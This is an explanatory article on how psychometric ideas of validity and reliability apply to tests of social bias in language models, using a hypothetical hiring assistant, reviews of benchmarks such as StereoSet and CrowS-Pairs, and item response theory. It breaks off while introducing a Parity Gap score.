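# Validity and Reliability in Tests of AI Bias

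## What validity and reliability mean for a bias test

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Firms use such models to sort job applications, answer customers and summarise medical notes. Researchers have worried for about a decade that the models have social biases, meaning they treat or portray people differently according to gender, race, religion, age or some other characteristic. Testers cannot measure a model's bias directly, so they give the model sentences, questions or documents, record its responses and use them to calculate a score.

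That score can mislead if it reflects something other than bias (poor validity) or comes out differently each time someone repeats the test (poor reliability). Both terms come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measuring things no one can observe, such as intelligence or self-control.

Suppose a firm uses an AI hiring assistant that reads applications and recommends whom to interview. In real use, it recommends 73% of men and 63% of women whose applications are otherwise the same. A bias gap is the difference in an outcome between two groups when everything else in the prompt (the text the model receives) is the same. Here the gap is 10 percentage points. Three teams who do not know this figure each write a test and run it three times. In their results, a minus sign means the gap favours women.

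| Test | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Low-reading | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scattered | −5 | 12 | 23 | 10 |

Reliability is how closely scores agree when someone repeats the measurement and changes only things that should not matter, such as the day of the week. The accurate test is reliable, and the low-reading test is even more so. The scattered test has low reliability, so a team that ran it once might have reported that the assistant favours women by 5 points or penalises them by 23.

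A construct is something testers want to measure but cannot observe directly, here the assistant's unequal treatment of men and women. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that construct for a stated use. The test that gives the low reading misses four-fifths of the gap, perhaps because its made-up applications are all so strong that the assistant recommends nearly everyone.

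Real testers don't have the figure of 10. Without it, the low-reading test looks like the best one, and running it a thousand more times would not expose the problem. So reliability is not sufficient for validity. It is still necessary, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this textbook rule to questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality.

Reliability is necessary for validity, even though the scattered test averages exactly 10. Its scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so an average of three runs has a standard error of about 8, and landing on 10 was luck. A single run is neither reliable nor valid. Averaging about 200 runs would bring the standard error down to 1 point. If the errors really do cancel out, that average could be a valid measure of the gap, but it would also be a reliable one.

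### The classical model

Classical test theory, which psychologists began to work out in the early twentieth century, puts this into an equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines the true score as the average of observed scores over endless hypothetical repetitions of the measurement. Despite its name, the true score can differ from the real value. The hiring assistant's true score on the low-reading test is 2, because the test gives 2 on average, even though the real gap is 10.

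Not all writers on AI use the term this way. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), a paper on scoring machine-written text, treats low validity as a systematic error that shifts the observed score away from the true score, so it uses "true" in the everyday sense.

Under the usual assumptions true scores and errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

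reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

The formula uses variances across test-takers, so it needs more than one assistant. Suppose the firm compares many assistants whose real gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 25), and each test's errors follow the same distribution for every assistant as for the first. The accurate test has an error variance of 1 and a reliability of 25/26, or 0.96. The scattered test has an error variance of about 199 and a reliability of 25/224, or 0.11.

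For the low-reading test, write V for the real gap and c for a constant error, here −8. The true score is then V + c. Adding a constant to every score shifts the average and leaves the variance where it was, so Var(T) is still 25. The random error is zero. Reliability comes out as 25/25, a perfect 1, for a test that is wrong by 8 points on every assistant. (If the test gave 2 for every assistant whatever its real gap, the formula would give 0/0 and no coefficient at all. Three runs on one assistant cannot separate these two cases.)

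Systematic errors that differ from model to model are worse, because they can raise the reliability coefficient. Lee and Harris point out that any variance from such errors that enters the coefficient counts as true-score variance. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how this could happen with language models. A small model may fail to understand the prompt and answer more or less at random, which produces no difference between groups, while a larger model understands the prompt and shows its bias. A test that ranks the small model as fairer would give the same ranking if repeated, even though the ranking partly reflects how well each model understands the prompt.

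Averaging does not remove an error that depends on the group. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate this with height. If someone is measured many times with a sound ruler, the average settles on their real height. But the average of heights listed on dating websites is too tall for both sexes, and more so for men, who overstate more, so a comparison based on these heights overstates the average difference between men and women. Jacobs and Wallach liken reliability to precision in statistics, and validity to the absence of systematic error.

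The reliability coefficient also depends on which models are tested. If the assistants on the market were nearly alike, with real differences whose standard deviation was only 1 point, the reliability of the accurate test would fall from 0.96 to 0.5, although the test had not changed. The standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the error in the units of the score, would stay at 1 point. The standard error is the useful number for a firm judging a single assistant.

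### How a language model's answers vary

People's answers to a questionnaire drift with mood, memory and fatigue. The sources of variation in a language model are more mechanical. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

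The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a low one concentrates them on the most probable token. At zero, where the formula no longer applies, the software should take the most probable token.

Temperature can change the bias gap itself as well as the scatter around it. Suppose the hiring assistant answers with one token, "yes" or "no", and that z for "yes" exceeds z for "no" by 1.00 for a man and by 0.54 for an equally qualified woman. At temperature 1 the assistant recommends 73% of the men and 63% of the women, which is the 10-point gap from above. At temperature 0.5 it recommends 88% and 75%, a gap of 13 points. At temperature 0 it always answers "yes", so there is no gap. If a tester chose temperature 0 for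 repeatability while the firm ran its assistant at 1, every run of the test would show a gap of zero. Real applicants differ in their margins, so the gap would rarely be exactly zero, but the score would still describe a temperature the firm doesn't use.

The sampling seed is the starting number in the formula a computer uses to produce random draws when generating text. With the same sampling seed, model, prompt and software, the text should come out the same. Fixing the seed makes runs agree, but three runs with the same seed count as only one independent run.

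The training seed determines the random starting values of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the random order in which the model sees the training data. Training again with a different seed but the same data and settings produces a different model, which may have a different bias gap.

Whether that counts as error depends on the object of measurement, meaning what the score is supposed to describe. A firm that has bought one finished assistant wants to know about that assistant, not the models that other training seeds would have produced. A researcher who says that a training method reduces bias is making a claim about all of those models. Van der Wal and colleagues count agreement between retrained models as a kind of test-retest reliability. It seems clearer to keep that term for repeated tests of the same model, since retraining may change the bias itself.

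Updates can also change a model's test results. Most testers reach a commercial model over the internet by its identifier, the name under which the provider offers it. The provider may put new weights behind the same identifier, or alter the hidden instructions and filters around the model. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that such a model stays the same over time. If a test gives a score of 10 in March and 4 in June, the cause may be random error or a real change in the assistant. Jacobs and Wallach note that the same doubt arises when measuring people's height, because adults get shorter as they age and even an accurate ruler will eventually give a different reading.

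### The main kinds of bias test

Bias tests differ in what they take from the model, and so in which of these sources of variation can touch them.

- Word-association tests look at the numerical vectors by which a model represents words, and check whether "manager", say, lies closer to "he" and "man" than to "she" and "woman".
- Sentence-pair tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, one of them in line with a stereotype and the other against it.
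- Question-answering tests pose a question that the text leaves open, such as which of two people seen running from a bombing planted the bomb, and count how often the model picks the stereotyped suspect.
- Matched-profile tests submit the same application, medical history or loan request with only the name or group altered, and compare the decisions.
- Open-ended writing tests let the model write freely, after which a judge, a person or another model, labels the text.

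The first two kinds of test use numbers from inside the model and involve no sampling, so a repeat on the same weights should give the same score. Many commercial models accept only prompts and return only text, so only the other kinds work on them. Scores from those tests can depend on the sampling seed and temperature, and in tests of open-ended writing they can also depend on the judge.

### Forms of reliability and validity

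Because so many things can vary between one measurement and the next, psychometricians split reliability into forms according to what they vary.

| Form of reliability | What the tester compares | With the hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The same test of the same model on different occasions | Monday's bias gap and Friday's |
| Parallel forms | Two versions of a test that should be interchangeable | The same applications under two wordings of the instruction |
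| Internal consistency | The items within one test | The gap on odd-numbered applications and on even-numbered ones |
| Agreement between raters | Different judges' labels for the same answers | Two people's verdicts on whether a rejection letter is demeaning |

A good result on one form of reliability does not guarantee a good result on another. Cronbach's alpha, the best-known index of internal consistency, is roughly the average agreement over all the ways of splitting a test into halves. A tester can compute it from a single sitting, so it does not reflect changes between sittings. Lee and Harris note that someone who cares about such changes but reports alpha will probably overstate reliability. More generally, they argue that no definition of a repetition is universally correct. Investigators have to decide which conditions may vary based on what they want to conclude, and more elaborate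 models then divide E among those conditions.

High agreement can also be easy to achieve. A test made up of copies of one item would have perfect internal consistency, as van der Wal and colleagues observe, but we would learn very little about bias from it.

Validity has its own forms, each a different sort of evidence.

| Form of validity | What the evidence has to show | With the hiring assistant |
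|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover every relevant part of the construct and nothing else | Applications for many occupations, not only nursing and engineering |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same or a related construct | Assistants with large gaps here also have large gaps on another team's test |
| Discriminant | Scores do not follow things they should have no link with | The gap does not grow merely because a model reads better |
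| Predictive | Scores forecast an outcome outside the test | Test gaps in spring match interview rates in autumn |
| Ecological | Scores agree with behaviour in realistic use | Invented applications give the same gap as the firm's own untidy ones |

The rows overlap. Van der Wal and colleagues treat predictive validity as convergent evidence that differs mostly in timing, since it becomes available after the test. They also say "divergent" where others say "discriminant".

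Convergent evidence is the easiest kind to overinterpret, since two tests with the same flaw will agree. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest and counts false arrests. Its scores would probably correlate well with those of any other system that relies on arrests, and this agreement would hide the flaw.

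### Validity belongs to a reading of the score

Psychometricians now mostly apply "valid" to interpretations of a test's scores, though people still say "a valid test" for short. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) reported that a committee of the American Psychological Association had found it necessary to distinguish four types of validity. Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick called the division into separate types fragmented and incomplete, and proposed one unified concept that covers both what a score means and the social consequences of using it. On this view, the different types are kinds of evidence for or against a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use.

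If the low-reading test falls 8 points short on every assistant, its scores are valid for ranking assistants but not for checking them against a fixed limit. A buyer who wants to rank assistants from least to most biased can rely on the test completely, because a constant shortfall doesn't change their order. But a regulator who approves any assistant with a measured gap below 5 points would approve this assistant despite its real gap.

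Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that testers must re-examine a measuring instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. For example, van der Wal and colleagues caution that a measure that is valid in one language may not be valid in another.

Theorists still disagree about whether validity should include the social consequences of using a test. Messick includes them, as do Jacobs and Wallach. Van der Wal and colleagues exclude them, arguing that the effects of using a test have no bearing on whether it measures what its makers intended. For someone running a bias test, the dispute may matter less than it seems, because both sides require a written statement of how the score will be interpreted, and both can recognize the regulator's mistake.

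### From psychology to fairness research

Measurement theory of this kind was standard in psychology, education and political science long before computer scientists took much notice. Jacobs and Wallach brought it into research on the fairness of computer systems. They observe that such systems often rely on constructs, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care, and that the systems' builders tend to confuse the construct with the data used to represent it. They argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come directly from a mismatch between the two.

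Researchers have described software that picked patients for extra medical support, using the future cost of their care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had different costs from white patients with similar needs because they had had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. This failure of validity would not show up as variation between runs.

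To illustrate reliability, they retell the story of a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. It is implausible that his teaching improved that much, which suggests the score was unreliable.

Jacobs and Wallach kept only test-retest reliability. They dropped agreement between raters as less relevant to quantitative methods, which is reasonable for software that outputs a number. It suits language models less well, because a person or a program has to label open-ended text. van der Wal and colleagues, who applied the approach to bias in language technology, restored agreement between raters, between test items and between parallel versions of a test. Wallach and colleagues later extended the approach to generative AI in general. Their running example is a count of text that demeans social groups, and they discuss whether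 linguists, members of the groups concerned, or paid crowdworkers should label it.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, says construct validity still receives limited attention. It cites a review of 84 papers, of which 83% covered technical performance and 30% included any human-centred evaluation. These figures are only indirect evidence about validity, since a human-centred evaluation can also be invalid.

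Methods for testing people also transfer imperfectly to models. Psychologists can easily test hundreds of people, and many of their statistics assume samples that large, but hundreds of separately trained language models are much harder to obtain. Van der Wal and colleagues add that every borrowed idea requires deciding what counts as the test-taker, for instance the general model as it comes out of training or a version later adapted to a task. They ask researchers to state that decision explicitly, because the same reliability figure means something different in each case.

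## Defining the bias and choosing the test items

Before testers can measure a model's bias, they have to decide what counts as bias. This means specifying which groups to compare, what harm to look for, where people will use the model and what standard to hold it to. A mistake in any of these makes the test invalid.

The standard for how a fair model should behave is the easiest part to leave out. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless et al., 2023) discusses a published item that asks a model to fill the blank in "People who came from ___ are pirates". The more the model favours particular countries, such as Somalia over Austria, the more biased it is judged to be. But Austria has no coast, and it isn't obvious that a fair model should ignore this. One alternative would be to require the same gap between Somalia and Austria for "seamen" as for "pirates". Nobody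 can interpret the score unless the tester picks a standard and defends it.

### From a vague claim to a test item

Wallach and colleagues split the work into four levels, a scheme that *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses to criticise AI evaluation more broadly. A background concept is the loose idea people start with. A systematised concept is the definition the tester commits to. The instrument is the test itself, and the measurements are what comes out of it. For the hiring assistant, the levels might look like this:

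| Level | With the hiring assistant |
|---|---|
| Background concept | "The assistant is biased against women" |
| Systematised concept | When a woman and a man are equally qualified for a job at this firm, the assistant is less likely to recommend the woman for interview |
| Instrument | Pairs of applications that differ only in the name, submitted with the firm's own instructions |
| Measurements | 73% of men and 63% of women recommended, a gap of 10 points |

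One item could be a warehouse supervisor job application from someone with six years' experience, signed "James Clarke" in one copy and "Emily Clarke" in the other. The outcome for each copy is yes or no, and the standard is equal treatment.

Each of these decisions leaves something out. The names cover only two genders, and they may also suggest age or class, so a careful tester would use many different names. The test also measures only who gets an interview. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026) draws the usual distinction between allocative harms, where a system distributes opportunities unfairly, and representational harms, where it portrays a group badly or leaves it out. An assistant with a gap of zero could still cause representational harm by writing demeaning rejection letters to women.

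Equal treatment is not always the right standard either. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues contrast two developers. One wants a model's links between genders and jobs to match the real workforce without exaggerating it, and the other wants no link at all. The same model could pass one developer's test and fail the other's. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also point out that a model that produced equally negative text about every group would meet the standard of equal treatment, though few companies would want to release it. Van der Wal and colleagues note that software for detecting heart conditions needs to take a patient's sex into account.

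The scoring rule is part of the definition too. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), an audit of stereotypes in several languages, gives each model the same item k times, counts the stereotyped choices X, and computes

B = 2|X − k/2| / k

With ten answers, a five–five split scores 0. Ten stereotyped answers score 1, but so do ten answers against the stereotype, because the formula drops the sign. The audit states that B measures how concentrated the choices are, not their direction or any harm. A model that chose by flipping a fair coin would average about 0.25, since ten flips rarely split evenly. A score of 0.25 therefore doesn't establish mild stereotyping, because chance alone could produce it and the score doesn't show which way the answers lean.

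The intended use determines which of several reasonable tests to believe. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, imagine a researcher studying whether language models affect hiring who finds two relevant papers. In one, models consistently pair male names with jobs like surgeon and female names with jobs like nurse. In the other, a model gives equivalent scores to men's and women's résumés of comparable quality. Both results can be true, because linking names to jobs is a different task from judging candidates. Morehouse and colleagues cite a principle from psychology that a measure predicts best when it is as specific as the outcome it is meant to predict. In one study of people, attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted responses to a case of workplace hair discrimination better than general attitudes to Black people did.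 By the same reasoning, a firm that uses a model to score résumés should give more weight to the résumé test.

### What the score describes

A tester also has to choose the object of measurement. The table shows what counts as error under four common choices.

| Object of measurement | Variation that counts as error | Variation that is part of the result |
|---|---|---|
| One model version | Random draws; which applications the tester happened to write | Differences from other versions |
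| A deployed product | Random draws; choice of applications | Effects of the firm's instructions, filters and temperature; changes after an update |
| A training method | All of the above sources of chance, plus the training seed | Differences from other methods |
| A class of models | Which models the tester happened to include | Differences from other classes |

*BiAxisBias* (2026) applies generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, to bias scores. The tester defines a universe of possible observations and treats items and test conditions as facets of it. The more the score varies across a facet, the less a result from a few items or conditions can represent the whole universe.

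Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs of applications at temperature 0, where repeated runs give identical results. The assistant recommends only the man in 14 pairs, only the woman in 4, and treats both alike in 82. The gap is 10 points, with no random error for those 100 pairs. But the firm cares about the applications it will receive next year. If the 100 pairs are a random sample of those, the standard error is √((0.14 + 0.04 − 0.10²)/100), or about 4 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 18. Repeating the run would not narrow that interval, but using 400 pairs would halve it. If the tester invented the applications, they aren't a random sample, and the interval understates the uncertainty.

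The same reasoning applies to the choice of models. *From Language to Country to Valence* treats its six models as a fixed set and warns that a ranking shared by all six may not hold for other models. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reviewed 90 bias tests and found that 42% had been run on a single model and 74% on three or fewer, so it is hard to tell which findings apply to language models in general.

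Researchers disagree about whether a language model is more like one person taking a test or a population of people. Psychometrics usually assumes a single test-taker with fairly stable traits. Van der Wal similarly defines model bias as a latent disposition that is relatively stable but appears differently under different conditions. A finished model has one fixed set of weights, which supports this view.

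Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people can report and control, from implicit bias, which is more automatic. Some computer scientists have applied this distinction to models, but Morehouse and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it carries over. They argue that in people, explicit attitudes reflect an individual's beliefs, while a growing body of work suggests that implicit attitudes reflect a society's. Average implicit-bias scores for a region, for example, often predict real outcomes better than individuals' scores do. A model learns from text written by an enormous number of people, so it is unclear what its individual beliefs would be. Morehouse and colleagues also report that associations in language data track people's implicit attitudes but not their explicit ones, as one would expect if a model resembles a population.

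The choice matters when a model answers differently in different roles. Suppose a model gives a sexist answer when told to act as a 1950s manager and a fair one when told to act as a modern recruiter. On the single-person view, the role is a disturbance that the tester should hold constant or average out, while on the population view the spread across roles is a finding. Van der Wal mentions a third possibility, that one model under different system prompts (standing instructions from the provider) counts as several individuals. The firm with a hiring assistant should test the model with the system prompt it will use. The dispute matters more to researchers who want to describe a model's bias in general, because they have to decide which roles to include before they can compute an average.

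### Is "bias" one construct?

Some researchers think the word "bias" is too vague to measure. Papers use it for stereotyped associations, abusive text and unequal decisions, among other things. Nobody has shown that these share a cause or a scale, so a single score for all of them may not describe any of them accurately. They argue that testers should drop the general term and measure something more definite, such as stereotyping or a particular harm to users.

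Van der Wal and colleagues reply that a field can make progress without an agreed definition, as psychologists have learned a good deal about intelligence without settling on one. On this view, researchers need a roughly shared idea of bias, and each needs to state their assumptions explicitly. They add that this does not mean "everything goes". They also see a use for measuring bias inside a model, apart from any one application, since developers use the same model in many applications and can't test them all.

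Narrower terms such as "stereotype" can be ambiguous too. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that some papers define stereotypes as commonly held beliefs about a group, while others define them as negative beliefs. The idea that Asian people are good at maths is a stereotype under the first definition but arguably not under the second. This supports van der Wal and colleagues, because a tester who replaces "bias" with "stereotyping" still has to state their assumptions.

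The comparison with intelligence is weaker than it looks, though. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, so psychologists have reason to think the tests have something in common. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge that many bias measures meant for the same construct do not correlate positively. Their reply therefore justifies studying bias without an agreed definition, but not using a single overall bias score.

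Content validity depends on which parts of a bias a test covers. CrowS-Pairs, a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test items with a scoring rule), covers nine types of bias and produces one overall score. Van der Wal and colleagues want its users to check whether the nine types belong together. They suggest that even gender bias may have separate components, such as stereotypes about women and treating men as the default. The Turkish word for "sibling" is gender-neutral, and speakers can add a word for the sex. A system translating into Turkish could show bias by adding that word for a sister who plays football but not for a brother who does, and a test translated from English might have no item that detects this.

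### How clearly published tests define bias

Van der Wal and colleagues require testers to state their assumptions. To check how often testers do this, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues collected 77 papers containing 90 tests that use prompts or sentence templates, and recorded what each test was supposed to measure and how.

- 11% of the tests were unclear about which bias they studied.
- 22% were unclear about how a good model should behave.
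- 71% gave no reason for the words chosen to represent each group, and 20% did not even list them.
- 87% covered only English.

The reviewers made many of these judgements individually, after checking their agreement on a tenth of one batch of papers. They describe their approach as generous. If it was, unclear definitions may be more common than they reported.

They also found tests whose methods did not match their definitions of bias. About a quarter of the tests looked for bias by checking whether text about marginalised groups had a more negative tone. A tester using this method would miss stereotypes that sound pleasant, such as the idea that women are naturally caring. Other papers borrowed word lists without checking that the words suited their tests. One used "schoolgirl" to represent women in general, although the word has pornographic associations that "schoolboy" lacks.

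Sometimes a choice that improves validity makes a test less reliable. Letting a model write freely covers more of what it might do in practice, but the results depend more on settings such as temperature. A test with a fixed list of possible answers is easier to repeat but captures fewer kinds of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that authors rarely discuss this trade-off.

Language-model benchmarks in general have this problem. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 of them. More than half had a contested definition or none, and almost half had no reported argument or evidence for their validity.

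### Faults in the items themselves

Test items can be bad even when the bias is clearly defined. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks built from pairs of contrasting sentences.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compare the probabilities a model gives to sentences written by crowdworkers, people paid for small tasks online. StereoSet varies the attribute assigned to a group, while CrowS-Pairs varies the group. WinoBias and Winogender use sentences that researchers wrote themselves, in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, for instance whether "he" is the worker or the nurse.

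Four co-authors read items independently, merged their notes into a list of faults, and then labelled 100 random items from each dataset, except Winogender, where they labelled all 120. The list has 22 kinds of fault in individual pairs. Some are faults in the construct, such as a "stereotype" that harms nobody, and others are faults in its execution, such as typing errors or pairs that compare unrelated groups.

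| Benchmark | Sentence pairs | No listed fault | No fault beyond basic slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, sentence after a context | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar decides the answer | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, world knowledge decides the answer | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

The right-hand column does not count basic slips, such as bad grammar or mismatched topics, as faults. Its figures are only slightly higher than those in the column beside it, so careless editing explains little of the problem.

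The paper takes its title from a StereoSet item that is supposed to measure racial stereotypes. The context sentence is about liking Norwegian salmon (misspelled), and the model must choose between two continuations, one in which an exchange student starred in art shows and one in which the student starred on the football team. Neither continuation is about salmon, and Norwegian is a nationality, not a race. Another StereoSet pair describes a civil servant as either "a bureaucrat" or "a bee keeper" at heart, which is not much of a harmful stereotype. A CrowS-Pairs item compares betting on a Scottish horse with betting on an American one.

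An in-house editor then counted each fault in the same samples. Unnatural wording affected about a third of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs items. In 39 of about 100 single-sentence StereoSet items, the groups or attributes were not comparable. In 33 CrowS-Pairs items, the two sentences did not differ in how stereotyped they were. According to the paper, these counts are probably too low, because readers can record only the faults they notice.

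Some faults are visible only in the dataset as a whole. CrowS-Pairs often uses "white" as the contrast for groups not defined by race, including "poor" (18 times) and "mentally ill" (7 times). The scoring of both crowdsourced benchmarks assumes that an unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time, but neither set of pairs was balanced to make that true. Every pair also counts equally, so the item about the horse affects the score as much as an item about violence.

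Blodgett and colleagues read the sentences without running any models, so their counts show how common the faults are but not how much the faults affect a score. The counts still make the total score harder to interpret. If a model prefers the "stereotyped" sentence 60% of the time, and most pairs don't clearly contain a stereotype, the figure could reflect ordinary word frequencies as easily as prejudice.

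Developers kept using these benchmarks anyway. Van der Wal reproduces a table from Google's documentation for Gemma 1.0, a 2024 model. The table lists CrowS-Pairs scores of 45.82 and 51.33 for the model's two sizes, without an explanation of what the values represent.

Later researchers have corrected some of the material. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses a version of CrowS-Pairs in which Névéol and colleagues revised some of the English pairs. It also recomputes the bias scores for BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, from reference labels. *GG-BBQ* (2025), a German adaptation of BBQ, replaces the original scoring formula because of its limitations. It also lists versions of BBQ in seven other languages, from Basque to Korean. Revision helps most with wording and labels, and correcting the spelling in the salmon item would still leave it without a racial stereotype.

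*COBIAS* (Govil, Jain and colleagues, 2025) audited test items for missing context. For example, a statement that men are better than women at physical labour may be discriminatory in a job interview and neutral in a discussion of biology. The study took 2,291 statements from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, added different contexts to each, and measured how much a model's behaviour changed. Items from CrowS-Pairs and Winogender were markedly less dependable than those from other benchmarks. The resulting score agreed fairly well with human judgement (a correlation of 0.65), but human judgement was itself unreliable. Three annotators with different backgrounds agreed no more than chance would predict on where context could be added. Two specialists in human–computer interaction agreed well, but this may show only that people with the same training look for the same things.

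### Edits that should not matter

Another way to check items is to change something irrelevant and see whether the score moves. In 2022 two teams did this independently, using language models far weaker than today's.

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) edited sentences from Winogender, a test that scores a model by how often swapping "he" for "she" changes the person it links to the pronoun. In one of the test's sentences, an engineer tells a client that he must make all future payments on time. The researchers replaced "future" with "upcoming", or added that the client had just returned from the beach. Edits like these changed which models looked fairest. SpanBERT appeared less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when the researchers added a clause about the other person in the sentence, such as the client.

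One benchmark asks whether "the doctor bought a bagel" implies that "the man bought a bagel". The correct answer is that it is impossible to tell. Making both sentences negative ("did not buy") cut one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40. When researchers drew 100 random samples, each with a tenth of the benchmark's occupations, the scores of three models overlapped so much that their ranking depended on the sample.

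Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote the templates of four existing tests and had language-technology experts review the changes. For a program that labels the emotion in a sentence, 13 of 40 rewritten templates changed the conclusion about gender bias. Nine of these removed a significant difference, three did the reverse, and one switched the favoured gender. The results changed most in a test of which traits a model links to men. With the template "[person] is [trait]", the model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly to men than to women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

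Both teams' results show low parallel-forms reliability and also point to poor validity. Selvam and colleagues suggest that a model may simply tend to link a pronoun to the nearest person, which the test would record as gender bias. However, some of the change in scores may not be error, because some edits may affect meaning in ways that matter for gender. Seshadri and colleagues required only that the edited sentences have a similar meaning, and "was" may suggest a past in which gender roles differed.

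Newer work uses the same approach. *BiAxisBias* keeps each stereotype fixed and varies how the test presents it, while *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) inserts language learners' mistakes into benchmark prompts without changing the words for groups. Question wording and answer options can shift scores on current models too. Test writers should therefore write several versions of each item from the start and report how much scores vary across them.

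### Finding items that do not discriminate

Item response theory provides a statistical way to check individual test items. Van der Wal and colleagues illustrate the idea with an arithmetic test. If it asks children to calculate 8!, 9! and 10! (8! is 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1), it can separate excellent students from very good ones, but everyone else will score zero. Likewise, a bias item can distinguish between models at one level of bias but not at another.

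The theory estimates a level of bias θ for each model, along with two numbers for each item. In a common version,

P(stereotyped answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the level of bias at which a model gives the stereotyped answer half the time, and a, the discrimination, is how sharply the item separates models around that level. The table compares three invented items for a less biased model (θ = −1) and a more biased one (θ = 1).

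| Item | a | b | Less biased model | More biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Flat | 0.1 | 0 | 48% | 52% |
| Extreme | 2 | 3 | 0% | 2% |

The flat item, perhaps one about horses, adds mostly noise. The extreme item works as designed but would be useful only for testing models far more biased than these.

Bachmann, van der Wal and colleagues (2024), in *fl-IRT-ing with Psychometrics to Improve NLP Bias Measurement*, argue that makers of bias benchmarks should use such estimates to delete or rework weak items, and to check that a benchmark can detect both subtle and severe bias. The method can also distinguish biased answers from refusals. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), which measures socio-economic leanings, uses a two-stage model to do this, so that an LLM does not appear neutral merely because it refuses to answer.

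The estimates require answers from many models, and answers from models derived from the same model are not independent. The estimates may also fail to carry over between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of ability tests and found that items' discrimination in one language correlated with their discrimination in another at only about 0.1 on average. Bias items might behave differently, but the items a tester keeps after screening in English may not be the best ones in German.

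The formula also assumes that all models can be placed on one scale. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that under this assumption, a model with a higher θ must have a higher predicted score on every item. Real models can differ in which items favour them. For example, a model might stereotype by religion but hardly at all by gender. This is another reason to doubt that bias is one construct, and the simplest remedy is to analyse each type of bias separately.

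An item that discriminates well between models is not necessarily valid, because it may separate them by reading ability instead of bias. An item that does not discriminate between them can still matter. If every assistant on the market rejects the same qualified woman, a benchmark maker who followed the statistics would delete that item because it does not help rank the assistants, but a regulator checking them against a fixed limit would need to keep it.

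## How question format changes the bias that is measured

After choosing their items, testers must decide how to ask about them. With the hiring assistant, they could show it one application at a time and ask whether to interview the applicant. Or they could show it a man's and a woman's application together and ask which applicant to interview. Both formats use the same applications and seem to measure gender bias in hiring, but their scores can differ widely.

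In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (2024), Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki gave reasons to distrust a bias score from a single prompt. Studies from 2025 and 2026 go beyond varying the wording of prompts and change the kind of answer the model has to give.

### One group at a time, or two at once

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) rewrites questions from existing benchmarks in two formats. In the isolated format, the model considers one group and answers yes or no, for example on whether a school should hire Mary to teach maths. In the comparative format, it must choose between two groups, for example on whether the school should hire Mary or James. In the main tests, nothing in the prompt settles the answer.

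Most of the results come from five benchmarks and 10 core models, with 9 more in an appendix. All 19 models have weights that anyone can download. Each model answered every prompt 25 times at temperature 0.7, which averages out much of the random variation. By default, the prompts included an instruction to reason step by step. In the comparative format, every pair of options appeared in both orders so that a tendency to pick option A would cancel out.

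The score is the Parity Gap:

PG = (1/n) Σ [P₊(c) − P₋(c)]

Here n is the number of contexts (scenarios or sentence pairs), and P₊(c) and P₋(c) are the model's preferences for the two targets in context c. The plus target is the stereotyped option in some benchmarks and a group, such as women, in others. The gap ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means parity.

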